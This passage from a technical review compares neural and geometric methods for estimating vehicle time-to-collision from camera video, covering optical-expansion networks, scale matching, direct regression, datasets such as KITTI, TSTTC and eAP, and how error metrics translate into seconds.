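Training the expansion network requires examples with known expansion, which the datasets do not include. Yang and Ramanan calculated it from the true flow by fitting a matrix to the 7-by-7 patch around each pixel, and discarded pixels where the fit was poor. The true motion-in-depth is easier to obtain because it is the depth of a point in the second frame divided by its depth in the first. Training reduced the errors in the logarithms of both quantities. They trained first on two synthetic datasets, Driving and Monkaa, and then on 160 of KITTI's 200 labelled pairs, keeping the other 40 for testing.

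They also tried a self-supervised method, which needs only video. It takes a patch of the first frame, resizes it by the predicted expansion, and compares it with the patch of the second frame that the flow points to. If the predicted expansion is wrong, the patches match less well, and training adjusts the network to improve the match.

The self-supervised network had an average error of 336 on the KITTI test pairs, against 245 for a supervised one. These errors are differences between the logarithms of the estimated and true expansion, multiplied by 10,000. They are on the same scale as the MiD error, which uses the logarithm of η, because η is the inverse of s. The supervised network trained only on synthetic scenes, while the self-supervised one trained on 6,800 unlabelled images from KITTI itself, so exact labels helped more than realistic images. The comparison is not entirely fair,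 though, because the self-supervised network also had to learn flow.

Both errors are very large for TTC. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, the growth in the image of a car 4 seconds away corresponds to 253 on this scale, so an error of 245 is almost as large as the signal. Depending on its direction, that error would change the estimate from 4 seconds to about 2 seconds or about 2 minutes. Further training on KITTI reduced the system's average MiD error to 75.

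### What happened when they removed parts

In an ablation study, Yang and Ramanan removed or replaced parts of their system to see how much each contributed. They used only Driving and Monkaa to train the versions that needed training, and tested them on KITTI and Sintel. The table gives the errors in expansion.

| Version | KITTI | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| Full expansion network | 245 | 78 |
| Network outputs the whole expansion instead of a correction to the raw fit | 255 | 83 |
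| Raw affine fit, with no expansion network | 363 | 131 |
| Network receives flow instead of the affine fit | 383 | 116 |
| Network receives image features instead of the affine fit | 450 | 174 |
| Matching over scales | 541 | 145 |

The geometry and the learning both contribute. Removing the expansion network raises the error on KITTI by almost half. A network that estimates expansion directly from the flow is slightly less accurate than the formula alone on KITTI but more accurate on Sintel, so which works better depends on the footage.

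Learning expansion directly from image features worked poorly on both datasets, even though this version first used the flow to align the features of the two frames. This is probably because expansion is a very small difference between two images that also differ in many other ways. The affine fit isolates that difference before the network processes it.

The version that matched over scales compared each part of the first frame with copies of the second at nine sizes, from half to double the original, and had the worst score on KITTI. Yang and Ramanan suggest that the signal in the image features was too weak. The sizes were also about 19% apart, while the example car grows by only 2.6% between frames, so the network had to interpolate finely between sizes. The study shows that these particular ways of learning from pixels failed when trained on a modest amount of synthetic data. Three years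 later, other researchers got matching over scales to work.

### Estimating flow and growth together

In a two-stage system, errors in the flow cause errors in the expansion. The flow errors also tend to be worst on approaching objects, because RAFT compares the two frames at the same scale. If a number plate is larger in the second frame, its features are different and the match is weaker.

*Learning Optical Expansion from Scale Matching* (Ling, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by changing RAFT's table of similarities. Its version, TPCV, compares the first frame with the second at full size, 75% and 50%. A number plate that has grown by a third matches best in the 75% copy, so the size of the best match shows how much the object has grown. For receding objects, TPCV shrinks the first frame and matches in the opposite direction, because enlarging the second frame would mean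 adding detail that the camera never recorded. RAFT's repeated corrections then update both the flow and the size ratio of every pixel, so the ratio can fall between the fixed sizes.

This lowered the MiD error on the 40 KITTI test pairs to 42.8. When Ling and colleagues put the ordinary table back, so that the network had to infer the size ratio without matching over scales, the error was 56.2, still well below Yang and Ramanan's 75. More than half of the improvement over the older system therefore came from other changes, such as using RAFT, training flow and growth together, and training for longer. The flow also improved on KITTI's official test, where the share of wrong pixels on moving objects fell from 6.9% for RAFT to 5.5%. It did not improve significantly on Sintel. The researchers attribute this to Sintel's many characters that bend and change shape, since the link between growth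 and depth assumes rigid objects.

Ling, Sun and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *ScaleFlow++*. Their network matches the first frame against five sizes of the second, from 50% to 150%. It starts from a quick estimate made on a coarser grid rather than from zero, which cuts the initial flow error on KITTI from 36.7 pixels to 11.0. RAFT's corrections draw mainly on the area around each block, so ScaleFlow++ uses a larger correction network that combines information from almost the whole frame. It needs only six rounds of corrections.

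They also pasted randomly shaped pieces of other images onto each pair of training frames and moved them through space in a known way. Random textures worked better than recognisable cars or people, which made the network overconfident in predicting how the hidden parts moved. Random textures forced it to match what was visible.

ScaleFlow++ reached a MiD error of 38.4. In its ablation study, which tested on KITTI after training only on synthetic scenes, matching over scales helped less than the paper's emphasis suggests. The pasted pieces lowered the error from 168 to 154, matching over scales lowered it to 144, and a different feature network lowered it to 138. The larger correction network and the quick first estimate together lowered it to 96. Most of that last gain came from the correction network, because the first estimate hardly changed the MiD error when the researchers tested it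 separately. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, improved results on Sintel but worsened them on KITTI, which the researchers attribute to ImageNet's lack of driving scenes.

The next table shows what these errors would mean for a car whose true time-to-collision is 4 seconds, if the error for that car equalled the average and the frames were 0.1 seconds apart.

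| System | MiD error | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Ramanan | 75 | 3.1 to 5.7 s |
| RAFT with a size output but no matching over scales | 56.2 | 3.3 to 5.1 s |
| TPCV | 42.8 | 3.4 to 4.8 s |
| ScaleFlow++ | 38.4 | 3.5 to 4.7 s |

For the example car, the error of ScaleFlow++ is equivalent to mismeasuring the width by about 0.18 pixels. That is impressive for a network that handles every pixel in the frame, but it does not yet give a precise TTC from a single pair of frames. The averages also cover all labelled pixels, most of them road, buildings and other background, so they may not reflect the accuracy on a particular vehicle. All four systems trained on 160 scenes from the same dataset as the test. Without any KITTI training, the error was 96, two and a half times 38.4, although the network in that test also had much less training overall.

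### Flow networks in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent advances have been in estimating the flow itself. *MegaFlow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from image features that other networks learned from huge collections of pictures. It matches each part of a frame against the whole of the next frame, then refines the result much as RAFT does. Without training on KITTI, it gets 10.7% of pixels wrong there, compared with 17.4% for RAFT, and its average error is 3.2 pixels instead of 5.0. Its training for optical flow still begins with FlyingChairs and other synthetic scenes.

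MegaFlow outputs only flow, but a developer could use it as the frozen first stage of a system like Yang and Ramanan's. It is hard to predict how much this would improve the TTC, because MegaFlow's advantage over other networks is greatest for large movements, while TTC depends on tiny differences between neighbouring vectors. *FlowIt* (2026) may be more relevant, because it recovers some very subtle movements that another network misses, such as snow shifting under a mallet. On the cleaner version of Sintel, its average error was 0.77 pixels, the lowest of the networks compared and about half of RAFT's. *RAFT-MSF++* (2026) estimates how points move in three dimensions from a single camera. It learns without labels and combines information over time.

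The amount of computation required is another obstacle. MegaFlow has 936 million parameters, compared with 5.3 million for RAFT, and took four days to train on 64 high-end processors. Boretti and colleagues say that even RAFT is too demanding for lightweight navigation in real time.

### Which steps an engineer can check

Yang and Ramanan's system is a geometry-structured network, and an engineer can inspect several of its intermediate results. The affine fit, the determinant and the final division are exact formulas. The flow is the output of a network, but it can be tested by moving the pixels of the second frame back along the flow and seeing whether they line up with the first. This test is weak on blank surfaces.

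The expansion and motion-in-depth networks are harder to check because they output corrections with no explanation. An engineer can still measure the size of the corrections by comparing the raw expansion with the refined expansion and the final motion-in-depth. If the raw fit gives a TTC of 2.2 seconds for the side of a turning car and the final estimate is 50 seconds, the system's safety depends on a learned inference that the car is turning. An engineer may have good evidence that such inferences are usually right, but cannot derive this one from a formula.

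The fitting error reveals only some kinds of bad flow. Suppose the flow error on the example car increases steadily from zero at the left edge to 0.225 pixels at the right, and vertically at the same rate. The fitting error is still zero because the affine fit is perfect, yet the TTC comes out as 3.4 or 4.9 seconds, depending on the direction of the error. A constant error across the car would be harmless, even if it were several pixels, as long as each vector still pointed to the right part of the car. Average flow error is therefore a poor guide to TTC error, which depends on how the flow error changes across an object.

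Flow can also be too unreliable to use. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* tried to compute a TTC for every pixel by using the optical flow network RAFT to align depth maps from successive frames. The alignment was so unreliable that the paper tracked a limited number of distinctive points instead.

Joint networks such as TPCV and ScaleFlow++ are more accurate but have fewer separate stages to inspect. They are trained to predict the size ratio directly from true depth ratios, so any correction for rotation happens during matching and refinement, and there is no uncorrected value to compare with the result. An engineer could still check the size ratio by fitting an affine map to the network's flow and comparing the resulting expansion with the ratio. If the two differ greatly on a rigid object that is not turning, at least one is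 wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that both are right, because the network computes them from the same table of similarities, and a bad match can distort both at once.

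## Networks that estimate time-to-collision without computing flow

Optical flow covers every pixel in the frame, including sky and buildings, while a braking system only needs to know how fast a few objects are growing in the image. Yang and Ramanan's system takes 200 milliseconds to process a pair of frames, nearly all of it to compute flow, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. Badki and colleagues also point out that errors in the flow carry over to any system built on it.

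Training data is another reason to leave flow out. Few real scenes have labelled flow, but researchers with LiDAR can label the TTC of whole vehicles in bulk. *TSTTC* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 200,000 labelled short sequences filmed from trucks. *Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces eAP, a driving dataset with 532,000 labelled objects. Without flow, though, a designer must decide how much of the geometry of image growth to build into the system and how much to leave to training.

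### Predicting the time directly

The simplest design takes in video frames and outputs a time in seconds, without any geometry. Manglik, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video*, tried this for a suitcase-shaped robot that a person with impaired vision pushes through a building. The usual alternative is to track each pedestrian and extrapolate their path, but small errors in detection or depth can then look like large changes in velocity.

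The dataset contains 13,658 video clips recorded in university corridors, with the distance to each person measured by LiDAR. Because people could not be asked to walk into the robot, the network predicts the time until someone comes within one metre of it. The input is six frames covering half a second. VGG-16, an image-recognition network, extracts features from each frame, and the final layers combine these into a single time estimate.

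The network's mean error was 0.753 seconds. Always answering 2.23 seconds, the average in the training clips, gave an error of 1.382 seconds, and tracking people and extrapolating gave 1.055. A version that used only one frame had a mean error of 0.879 seconds, which is about four-fifths of the improvement over the constant answer, even though a single picture contains almost no information about motion. A rough guess is possible without measuring how quickly a person grows in the image, because a person who looks large is close and people in corridors walk at similar speeds.

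Adding frames did not consistently reduce the error. With eight frames it was 0.913 seconds, worse than with one. The researchers chose six frames by comparing results on the test clips, so the six-frame error of 0.753 seconds is probably slightly too low. The error was also large when accuracy mattered most, averaging 0.60 seconds for people less than a second from the one-metre limit.

The network's target differs from TTC in two ways. The true time depends on what people did next, such as turning or speeding up, so the network has to forecast behaviour as well as measure motion. The target also uses a real distance, one metre, which images alone can't provide, so the network has to rely on the typical size of people and the height of its camera. Manglik and colleagues warn that the network might not work well with a different camera height, pushing speed or style of building. When someone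 was walking away from the robot, the network still predicted a near-collision within six seconds, because every clip in its training data ended in one.

### Classifying pixels against a time limit

Badki and colleagues simplified the output by predicting only whether the object at each pixel will reach the camera plane within a chosen time, rather than exactly when. A system that brakes when a collision is 2 seconds away does not need to distinguish a car 7 seconds away from one 9 seconds away.

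The chosen time corresponds to a size ratio. If the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, an object 2 seconds away has a motion-in-depth of 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95, so shrinking the second frame to 95% returns the object to its original size. An object that is still larger than in the first frame will arrive in less than 2 seconds, and one that is smaller will take longer. At 95%, the example car is 43.8 pixels wide in the second frame, down from 45 in the first, so it is more than 2 seconds away. For a limit of 5 seconds, the scale is 98% and the car is 45.2 pixels wide, so it will arrive within 5 seconds.

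The program computes 32 features for every 3-by-3-pixel block of each frame, scales the second frame's features rather than the picture itself, and passes both sets to another network. For each pixel, this network outputs the probability that the TTC is longer than the limit. The researchers trained it on TTC labels calculated from true depths, rather than on labels showing which regions had grown, so it could learn to correct for turning or slanted objects, whose apparent size is misleading. The scaling is exact geometry, but the network learns how to compare the two sets of features.

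Using several limits gives a more precise answer. If a pixel has a 90% probability of arriving later than 3 seconds and a 20% probability of arriving later than 5 seconds, it has a 70% probability of arriving between 3 and 5 seconds. Eight limits divide the possible times into nine ranges, and the program picks the most probable one.

To get a continuous value, the program computes the area under the curve of the probability of later arrival plotted against the time limit. For a car 4 seconds away, a perfect network would output 1 for every limit below 4 seconds and 0 for every limit above, so the area would be 4. A real network's probabilities fall gradually, but usually symmetrically around the right value, so the area stays about the same. The researchers also trained the network on this value, which improves the final estimate.

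In practice, they spaced the scale factors evenly rather than the times, and calculated the motion-in-depth from the area before converting it to a TTC. They used 24 factors between 0.5 and 1.3, about 0.035 apart. The example car's motion-in-depth of 0.975 is only 0.025 below that of an object at a constant distance. A continuous estimate at this range therefore depends on small differences in probability between neighbouring factors.

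Classifying a whole image of 1,152 by 384 pixels against one time-to-collision limit took 6.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre processor. That is more than 25 times as fast as the flow-based system. The program can check several limits in parallel because each calculation is independent. If the hardware can only run them one after another, 24 limits would take up to about 150 milliseconds, and most of the speed advantage would disappear.

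Because the calculations are independent, an engineer can also check them against each other. The probability of arriving after 3 seconds should never be lower than the probability of arriving after 5 seconds. The binary version doesn't enforce this, so a violation would reveal a mistake, though consistent answers could still all be wrong.

Flow was still useful in training. The researchers taught the same network to classify whether each pixel had moved further than a chosen distance horizontally or vertically, by shifting the features instead of scaling them. A network trained only on TTC misclassified 2.670% of pixels. Training on flow first reduced this to 1.174%, and continuing to train on flow alongside TTC reduced it to 1.013%, almost exactly the error of Yang and Ramanan's system. Some of the gain may have come from training on more scenes, because the flow training used two additional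 synthetic datasets.

A car 40 metres away covers less than 0.4% of an image this size, so the network could miss it completely and the 1% average error would hardly change.

### Matching one vehicle at many sizes

A warning system needs more than a TTC for every pixel. The road just in front of the bonnet has a very short TTC, and Khan, Rizvi and colleagues (2024) point out in *oTTC* that this causes false alarms unless another program identifies the objects. Many systems therefore start with the boxes from an object detector and estimate one TTC for each object.

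Comparing the sizes of a vehicle's bounding boxes in two frames gives poor estimates of time-to-collision. When Shi and colleagues tried this on their truck footage, the average relative error was 54%. The boxes were accurate enough to locate a vehicle but not to measure how much its image grew between frames.

Their own methods use the boxes only to locate the vehicle. The program rescales the vehicle's current box by a series of candidate ratios and cuts a region of each size out of an earlier frame. It then resizes these regions to the dimensions of the current image of the vehicle and finds the best match. If that region was 87.5% as large as the current box before resizing, the vehicle's size ratio is 0.875.

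Pixel MSE, the simpler method, compares colour values pixel by pixel at 125 sizes and averages the three best ratios, giving more weight to closer matches. Deep Scale compares learned features at 20 sizes, and a final layer turns the similarities into a score for each ratio. Both methods also test small shifts of the region, in case the two boxes are centred on different parts of the vehicle. The table gives their errors on the test set.

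| Method | MiD error | Relative TTC error | Relative TTC error below 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of detector boxes | 214.5 | 54.0% | 58.2% |
| Ratio of boxes from a tracking network | 197.6 | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Pixel MSE | 40.5 | 28.7% | 10.9% |
| Deep Scale | 14.8 | 12.3% | 6.5% |

Once the detector has supplied the boxes, Pixel MSE follows only stated rules, so that part of the system is white-box. Pixel MSE removes most of the error that comes from comparing boxes, and below 3 seconds it is not much less accurate than the learned version. The learned features help more when the vehicle's image grows only slightly. For vehicles between 6 and 20 seconds away, they reduce the relative error from 29.2% to 13.1%.

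Deep Scale is also more robust than Pixel MSE to changing light and badly placed boxes. Without the small shifts, Pixel MSE's MiD error on the validation set rises from 41.0 to 73.3, while Deep Scale's rises only from 14.4 to 17.2. Both methods perform poorly when another object hides much of the vehicle. They also assume that the vehicle is flat and facing the camera.

Much of this accuracy comes from comparing frames half a second apart. When the gap was cut to 0.1 seconds, Deep Scale's relative error on the validation set rose from 12.1% to 29.5%, and Pixel MSE's rose from 29.9% to 95.7%. The noise formula predicts that a longer gap reduces the error, though the reduction here is smaller than the fivefold one expected if the error in the size ratio stayed the same. The longer gap also helps explain why matching over scales worked here when it had failed in Yang and Ramanan's ablation study.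 The example car grows by 14% in half a second, compared with 2.6% in a tenth of a second. However, the longer gap also makes the estimate respond late when the car ahead suddenly brakes.

### Estimating motion from a single image

Khan and colleagues gave an object detector an extra output that estimates each object's motion-in-depth from a single image. The usual formula then converts this to a TTC. With only one image, the network cannot measure how much an object grows in the image between frames, but they argue that it can use motion blur instead, since a moving object smears slightly while the shutter is open.

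Blur is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The edge of the example car moves at 5.6 pixels per second, so it would smear by only about a tenth of a pixel in a 20-millisecond exposure. A car pulling away at the same rate would smear by the same amount. The network can probably also use clues such as the vehicle's lane and whether its front or back is visible, combined with how traffic usually moves.

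The evidence that the network uses motion blur is indirect. The network was about 90% accurate at classifying objects as approaching or receding on two real datasets, but only 83% accurate on a synthetic one. The researchers attribute this difference to the synthetic images having no motion blur, but the datasets differ in many other ways. An analysis found that pixels at sharp edges most affected the TTC estimate. Blur is most visible at those edges, but they also show an object's size and shape.

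On two KITTI videos, the single-image network had an average MiD error of 107 per object, compared with 118 for Yang and Ramanan's system and 120 for that of Badki and colleagues. The comparison used only each object's centre pixel for the two older systems, which may have disadvantaged them. None of the three scores is good, since even an error of 107 would turn a true TTC of 4 seconds into an estimate of 2.8 or 6.9 seconds.

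Even so, it is striking that a network that uses a single image, and so cannot measure how an object grows between frames, can match two that compare frames. Typical traffic patterns may be enough for a respectable average score. They are a poor basis for emergency braking, because a car stopped in a motorway lane can look much like one travelling at normal speed in a single image.

### Learning two heights and leaving the rest to a formula

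Li and colleagues kept the two-frame formula but replaced its widths with heights. Their height-ratio network takes two frames 0.1 seconds apart, cropped to the object's box, and outputs the two heights, h1 and h2.

If the example car is 1.5 metres tall, its image grows by 0.96 pixels in height, slightly less than in width. However, height is more reliable when a vehicle turns. The derivation assumes that the object does not rotate relative to the camera and that its height is parallel to the image's vertical axis.

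This is a geometry-structured network in its plainest form, because the two heights are all it has to learn.

To measure how much the formula helped, Li and colleagues compared this network with one that predicted the TTC directly. Both used the same ordinary frames, training data and image-recognition network, ResNet-50. On the eAP test set, using the height ratio reduced the MiD error from 160.6 to 68.3. The error fell by more than half in every range of TTC, including for receding objects, and from 105.7 to 47.4 between 3 and 6 seconds. For a car 4 seconds away, an error of 105.7 means an estimate of 2.8 or 6.8 seconds, while 47.4 means 3.4 or 4.9 seconds.

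This is probably because TTC is an awkward quantity for a network to output. As the height ratio rises from 0.975 to 0.985, the TTC rises from 4 seconds to 6.7. It approaches infinity as the ratio nears 1, then jumps to a large negative number just above 1. A network that predicts seconds has to learn this jump from examples, whereas the ratio changes smoothly throughout.

The researchers changed the training objective as well as the output, which weakens the comparison. They trained the direct network to reduce its error in seconds, and the height-ratio network to reduce its error in the logarithm of the ratio, which is what the MiD error measures. Training a network to predict motion-in-depth directly, using the same logarithmic error, would isolate the contribution of the two heights.

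Li and colleagues also tested their networks on three other recordings, called FCWD, without retraining the networks. These results are more persuasive because they measure relative error in seconds.

| Method | Recording 1 | Recording 2 | Recording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regression from frames | 48.5% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Deep Scale | 25.4% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| Height ratio from frames | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.6% |
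| Geometric event-camera method | 9.8% | 11.5% | 14.0% |

For a car 4 seconds away, the direct network's average error would be about 2 seconds, and the height-ratio network's would be between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds. The direct network had probably learned associations between appearance and TTC that held in eAP but not in the new footage, whereas a size ratio relates to TTC in the same way on any road.

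The geometric method in the last row, which Li, Liao and colleagues published in 2024, did even better on every recording without learning from examples, though its advantage may come from the event camera as well as the geometry. FCWD also suits the method because the recordings come from the paper that introduced it, total only about three minutes, and show clear roads. On eAP, which has more varied traffic, the method did far worse than the height-ratio network.

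The formula does not guarantee that the network measures heights. Training compares only the ratio h1/h2 with the true ratio, so the network could double both outputs without penalty, and h1 need not match the car's height in pixels. The network could also, in principle, estimate the ratio from the appearance of the scene, as the single-image network must. That network uses the same final formula, so the formula alone does not make an estimate geometric.

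The ratio is easier to test. Giving the network the same frame twice should produce a ratio of 1. Enlarging the second copy by 2.6% should produce a TTC of about 4 seconds, whatever the vehicle looks like. A network that failed these tests would be relying on something other than growth. Passing would be good evidence that it measures growth correctly in the images tested, but not proof that it always does. The researchers warn that the network can mistake rapid camera rotation for approach, and suggest correcting for this with a motion sensor.

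### Dividing predicted depth by speed

A network can also estimate an object's distance from a single image, using clues such as the typical size of cars and the perspective of the road. Dividing this distance by the closing speed gives a TTC, but this method requires real-world scale, which isn't needed when TTC is estimated from how fast the object grows in the image.

Boretti and colleagues estimate time-to-collision (TTC) by dividing a coarse map of predicted depths by their robot's known speed. A depth that is 20% too large therefore gives a TTC that is 20% too long. The network may overestimate depth if it was trained on ordinary cars and is then shown an unusually small one, which looks further away than it is.

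Dividing distance by the camera's own speed is also correct only for stationary objects. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second with another car 40 metres ahead, this gives 4 seconds. If the other car is approaching at 10 metres per second, the true TTC is 2 seconds, and if it is driving away at the same speed, the gap isn't closing.

A program can instead calculate the closing speed from successive depth estimates. A scale error then cancels if it is the same in every frame, as an error in an assumed vehicle size does, but even a small change between frames distorts the TTC. If the estimate of the example car's distance is right in the first frame but 1% too large in the second, the car appears to have moved 0.61 metres instead of 1 metre, and the calculated TTC is 6.6 seconds. If the second estimate is 1% too small, the TTC is 2.9 seconds. A depth network with an average error of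 a few percent would be impressive by most standards, but unless its errors were nearly identical from frame to frame, the resulting TTC would be useless without heavy smoothing.

Some networks predict relative velocity as well as depth. Khan and colleagues compared their single-image network with one of these, FCOS3D, on the nuScenes dataset. They concluded that predicting motion-in-depth (MiD) directly was better, but the evidence is mixed. The overall MiD error was 376 for their network and 391 for FCOS3D. Their network did better on cars (351 against 415) but much worse on pedestrians (291 against 184). The obstacle avoidance system in *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* also needs depths in true metres, or at least a velocity with the same scale error as the depths.

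A braking system may still need the distance in metres. Doubling both the distance to a stationary car and the closing speed leaves the TTC unchanged, but the driver must brake twice as hard to stop in time.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a braking controller that gets distance from geometry and closing rate from a learned estimate of image growth. The paper compares a basic low-resolution version with one that adds this growth estimate and a learned correction to the distance. The learned parts prevented many false alarms but also made the system miss more real dangers. On average across three driving datasets, the share of braking episodes that were justified rose from 24% to 47%, while the share of episodes requiring braking in which the system braked fell from 73% to 62%.

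## Comparisons with ground truth and with range sensors

Researchers score camera estimates against reference values that also contain errors. These errors are usually smaller than the camera's, but they can become large when a car brakes suddenly, which is when an accurate TTC matters most.

### How researchers make a reference TTC

KITTI 2015 has no TTC labels, and Badki and colleagues found no other dataset that had them for every pixel. Like Yang and Ramanan, they calculated the labels from the ratio of each point's depths in the two frames.

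This requires very consistent depths. If the example car's second depth is 10 centimetres too large, the reference TTC is 4.4 seconds instead of 4, and if it is 10 centimetres too small, the reference is 3.6 seconds. The same 10-centimetre error in both frames would hardly matter. The depths of KITTI's moving cars come from fitted 3D models, so a slight shift in the fit between frames changes the reference TTC for the whole car. As Shi and colleagues point out, KITTI's creators also masked out moving objects that change shape, so KITTI scores do not cover people walking.

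For TSTTC, Shi and colleagues labelled whole vehicles instead of pixels. A detection program draws a 3D box around each vehicle in the LiDAR data, and the distance to the box's nearest corner serves as the vehicle's depth. To get the closing speed, the program fits a straight line to the depths from the last ten frames, ignoring outliers. This averages out most of the jitter in the boxes, but it assumes the closing speed stays constant for about a second.

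That assumption fails badly in the earlier example of the braking lead car. Half a second into the braking, the true TTC is 6.4 seconds, but an ordinary straight-line fit to the last ten depths gives about 27 seconds because half of those depths date from before the gap began to close. A fit to the last three gives 8 seconds.

Shi and colleagues anticipated this problem. They repeat the fit with three, five and ten frames, and if the results differ, they keep the one closest to the TTC calculated from a radar's speed measurement. In the example, they would keep the three-frame result, which is still 1.6 seconds too long. They do not use radar for every label because it cannot reach the most distant vehicles.

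They also had people correct the boxes in 1,000 training sequences. The MiD error between the TTCs from the corrected and automatic boxes was 6, or about 0.1 seconds for a car 4 seconds away. This is good evidence that the boxes are accurate, but it does not rule out a lag, because both sets of TTCs came from the same kind of line fit.

The eAP labels go through more processing. Li and colleagues detect vehicles with a program that combines LiDAR and camera data, link the detections into tracks with a Kalman filter, and smooth each track after the drive. Annotators then correct the boxes and check that each vehicle's speed curve is smooth and matches its motion. The reference TTC is the depth of the vehicle's nearest point divided by the relative speed along the camera's axis. Li and colleagues say their smoothing preserves emergency braking and sudden lane changes. An independent speed measurement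 would be a stronger check, since annotators looking for smooth curves may well accept a curve that has been smoothed too much.

*EvTTC* (2024), another dataset for event cameras, contains about 12 minutes of recordings, compared with nearly five hours for eAP. Its 32 scenarios, based on Euro NCAP tests, are also simpler, and Li and colleagues describe them as mostly one car following another on a straight road.

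Dangerous approaches are hard to collect on public roads. Shi and colleagues went through thousands of hours of truck footage and found that short TTCs were "extremely rare", especially for vehicles in the truck's own lane. They therefore selected their real sequences so that 14% have a TTC below 3 seconds, a threshold they based on the 2.7 seconds typical of collision warning systems. They also rendered artificial sequences with a neural network that reconstructs scenes in 3D, but training on these made no real difference to the test results. Li and colleagues instead told their drivers to speed up and slow down, which produced more TTCs below 6 seconds.

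This selection makes it possible to measure accuracy at short TTCs, but not how often a system would brake unnecessarily, because the data leave out most of the driving in which a false alarm could occur.

### Converting the scores into seconds

The MiD error compares the estimated motion-in-depth, η̂, with the true one, η:

MiD error = 10,000 × |ln η̂ − ln η|

When the frames are close together, ln η is nearly equal to −Δt/τ, so

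MiD error ≈ 10,000 × Δt × |1/τ̂ − 1/τ|

where τ̂ is the estimated TTC. The MiD error is therefore essentially an error in the growth rate, 1/τ. With frames 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 75 means that the growth rate is wrong by 0.075 per second. That is 15% of the growth rate of a car 2 seconds away, but 37.5% of the growth rate of a car 5 seconds away. The exact formula gives these ranges:

| MiD error | Estimates when the true TTC is 2 s | Estimates when the true TTC is 5 s |
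|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.64 to 2.56 s | 3.2 to 11.5 s |
| 75 | 1.75 to 2.33 s | 3.7 to 7.9 s |
| 38.4 | 1.86 to 2.16 s | 4.2 to 6.2 s |

With an error of 75, a car 13 seconds from collision could appear not to be approaching. A warning system can tolerate that because it does not need to act so early. The uncertainty is more serious at 2 seconds, where it is a third of a second, or nearly 7 metres at a closing speed of 20 metres per second.

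MiD errors from different datasets are not directly comparable. For example, Shi and colleagues convert Deep Scale's size ratio over half a second to the equivalent over a tenth of a second before scoring it, so Deep Scale's low MiD error on TSTTC is partly due to the longer gap between frames.

The relative TTC error is easier to interpret, but a few extreme values can dominate its average. An estimate that is too long can be wrong by any percentage, whereas one that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100% unless it is negative. On eAP, one version of an event-camera method called ETTCM had an average relative error of 17,703% for objects 3 to 6 seconds away, with a MiD error of 326. Another method had a relative error of only 54% in that range but a higher MiD error of 533. Shi and colleagues limit this effect by moving any estimate outside the dataset's range to the nearest end of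 that range.

Neither measure distinguishes overestimates from underestimates. If a car is 2 seconds away, estimates of 2.3 and 1.7 seconds both have a relative error of 15%, but the first delays braking, while the second only makes it start early.

A third measure, the threshold error, is the share of pixels that a program puts on the wrong side of a time limit. Sorting pixels this way is close to the decision a braking system has to make, but the score depends heavily on the scene. If the limit is one second and 95% of the pixels are more than a second from collision, a program that puts every pixel above the limit has a threshold error of only 5% but never detects a danger.

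Averages over pixels can also hide errors on vehicles. KITTI's official test scores moving objects separately from the background, using the depth a method predicts for the second frame. Ling and colleagues report that ScaleFlow++ gets this depth wrong for 2.1% of background pixels and 8.0% of pixels on moving objects. Some of those errors were already present in the first frame's depth, which came from a separate stereo network. The share of wrong pixels rises from the first frame to the second by 0.7 percentage points in the background and 4.6 points on moving objects.

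The choice of pixels can change which network scores better. ScaleFlow++ has a lower average MiD error than the older TPCV, but TPCV does slightly better on moving objects in the official test, where it gets 7.6% of depths wrong.

### One camera against two on KITTI

Yang and Ramanan compared their system with three stereo methods, FlowNet3, OSF and PRSM, on the 40 validation pairs. FlowNet3 is a neural network, while OSF and PRSM divide the scene into small rigid planes and search for the depths and motions that best fit the images. The threshold errors include only points that were getting closer.

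| Method | Cameras | Error at 1 s | Error at 2 s | Error at 5 s | MiD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet3, with further training | Two | 11.97% | 13.86% | 12.43% | 217 |
| OSF | Two | 6.94% | 7.78% | 8.74% | 115 |
| PRSM | Two | 5.91% | 5.72% | 6.10% | 124 |
| Yang and Ramanan | One | 4.21% | 4.07% | 4.51% | 75 |

The single-camera method performed best at every limit, even though the stereo methods used twice as many images and FlowNet3's further training included the test pairs.

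Geometry explains part of this result. A stereo pair calculates an object's distance from the disparity, which is the object's shift between the two views. Suppose the two cameras are half a metre apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. As the example car moves from 40 metres away to 39, its disparity grows from 12.5 pixels to 12.82, a change of 0.32 pixels. Its width in either image grows by 1.15 pixels. Both grow by the same percentage, but the car is 3.6 times as wide as the gap between the cameras, so its width changes by 3.6 times as many pixels.

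A quarter-pixel error in the second disparity measurement changes the distance by 2%, but it changes a TTC of 4 seconds to 2.3 or 17.8 seconds. The same error in the second width measurement gives 3.3 or 5.1 seconds. A stereo pair can therefore measure distance well but closing speed poorly.

Badki and colleagues tested OSF, PRSM and Yang and Ramanan's system on the same 40 pairs and got a different ranking. They averaged the threshold error over many limits up to 2 seconds. OSF misclassified 0.94% of pixels, compared with 1.01% for both their own network and Yang and Ramanan's, and 1.34% for PRSM. But their own network had the lowest MiD error, 73.55, compared with 115 for OSF. OSF probably does better on the threshold error because pixels with times-to-collision near such short limits mostly show nearby surfaces, where disparities are large and stereo works well, while the MiD error also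 includes distant surfaces, where disparities are small.

These results do not show that one camera is generally better than two. The test has only 40 scenes, and both single-camera networks were trained on other scenes from the same dataset. OSF and PRSM date from 2015 and take at least five minutes per pair of frames on an ordinary processor, so neither is a realistic alternative for use in a car.

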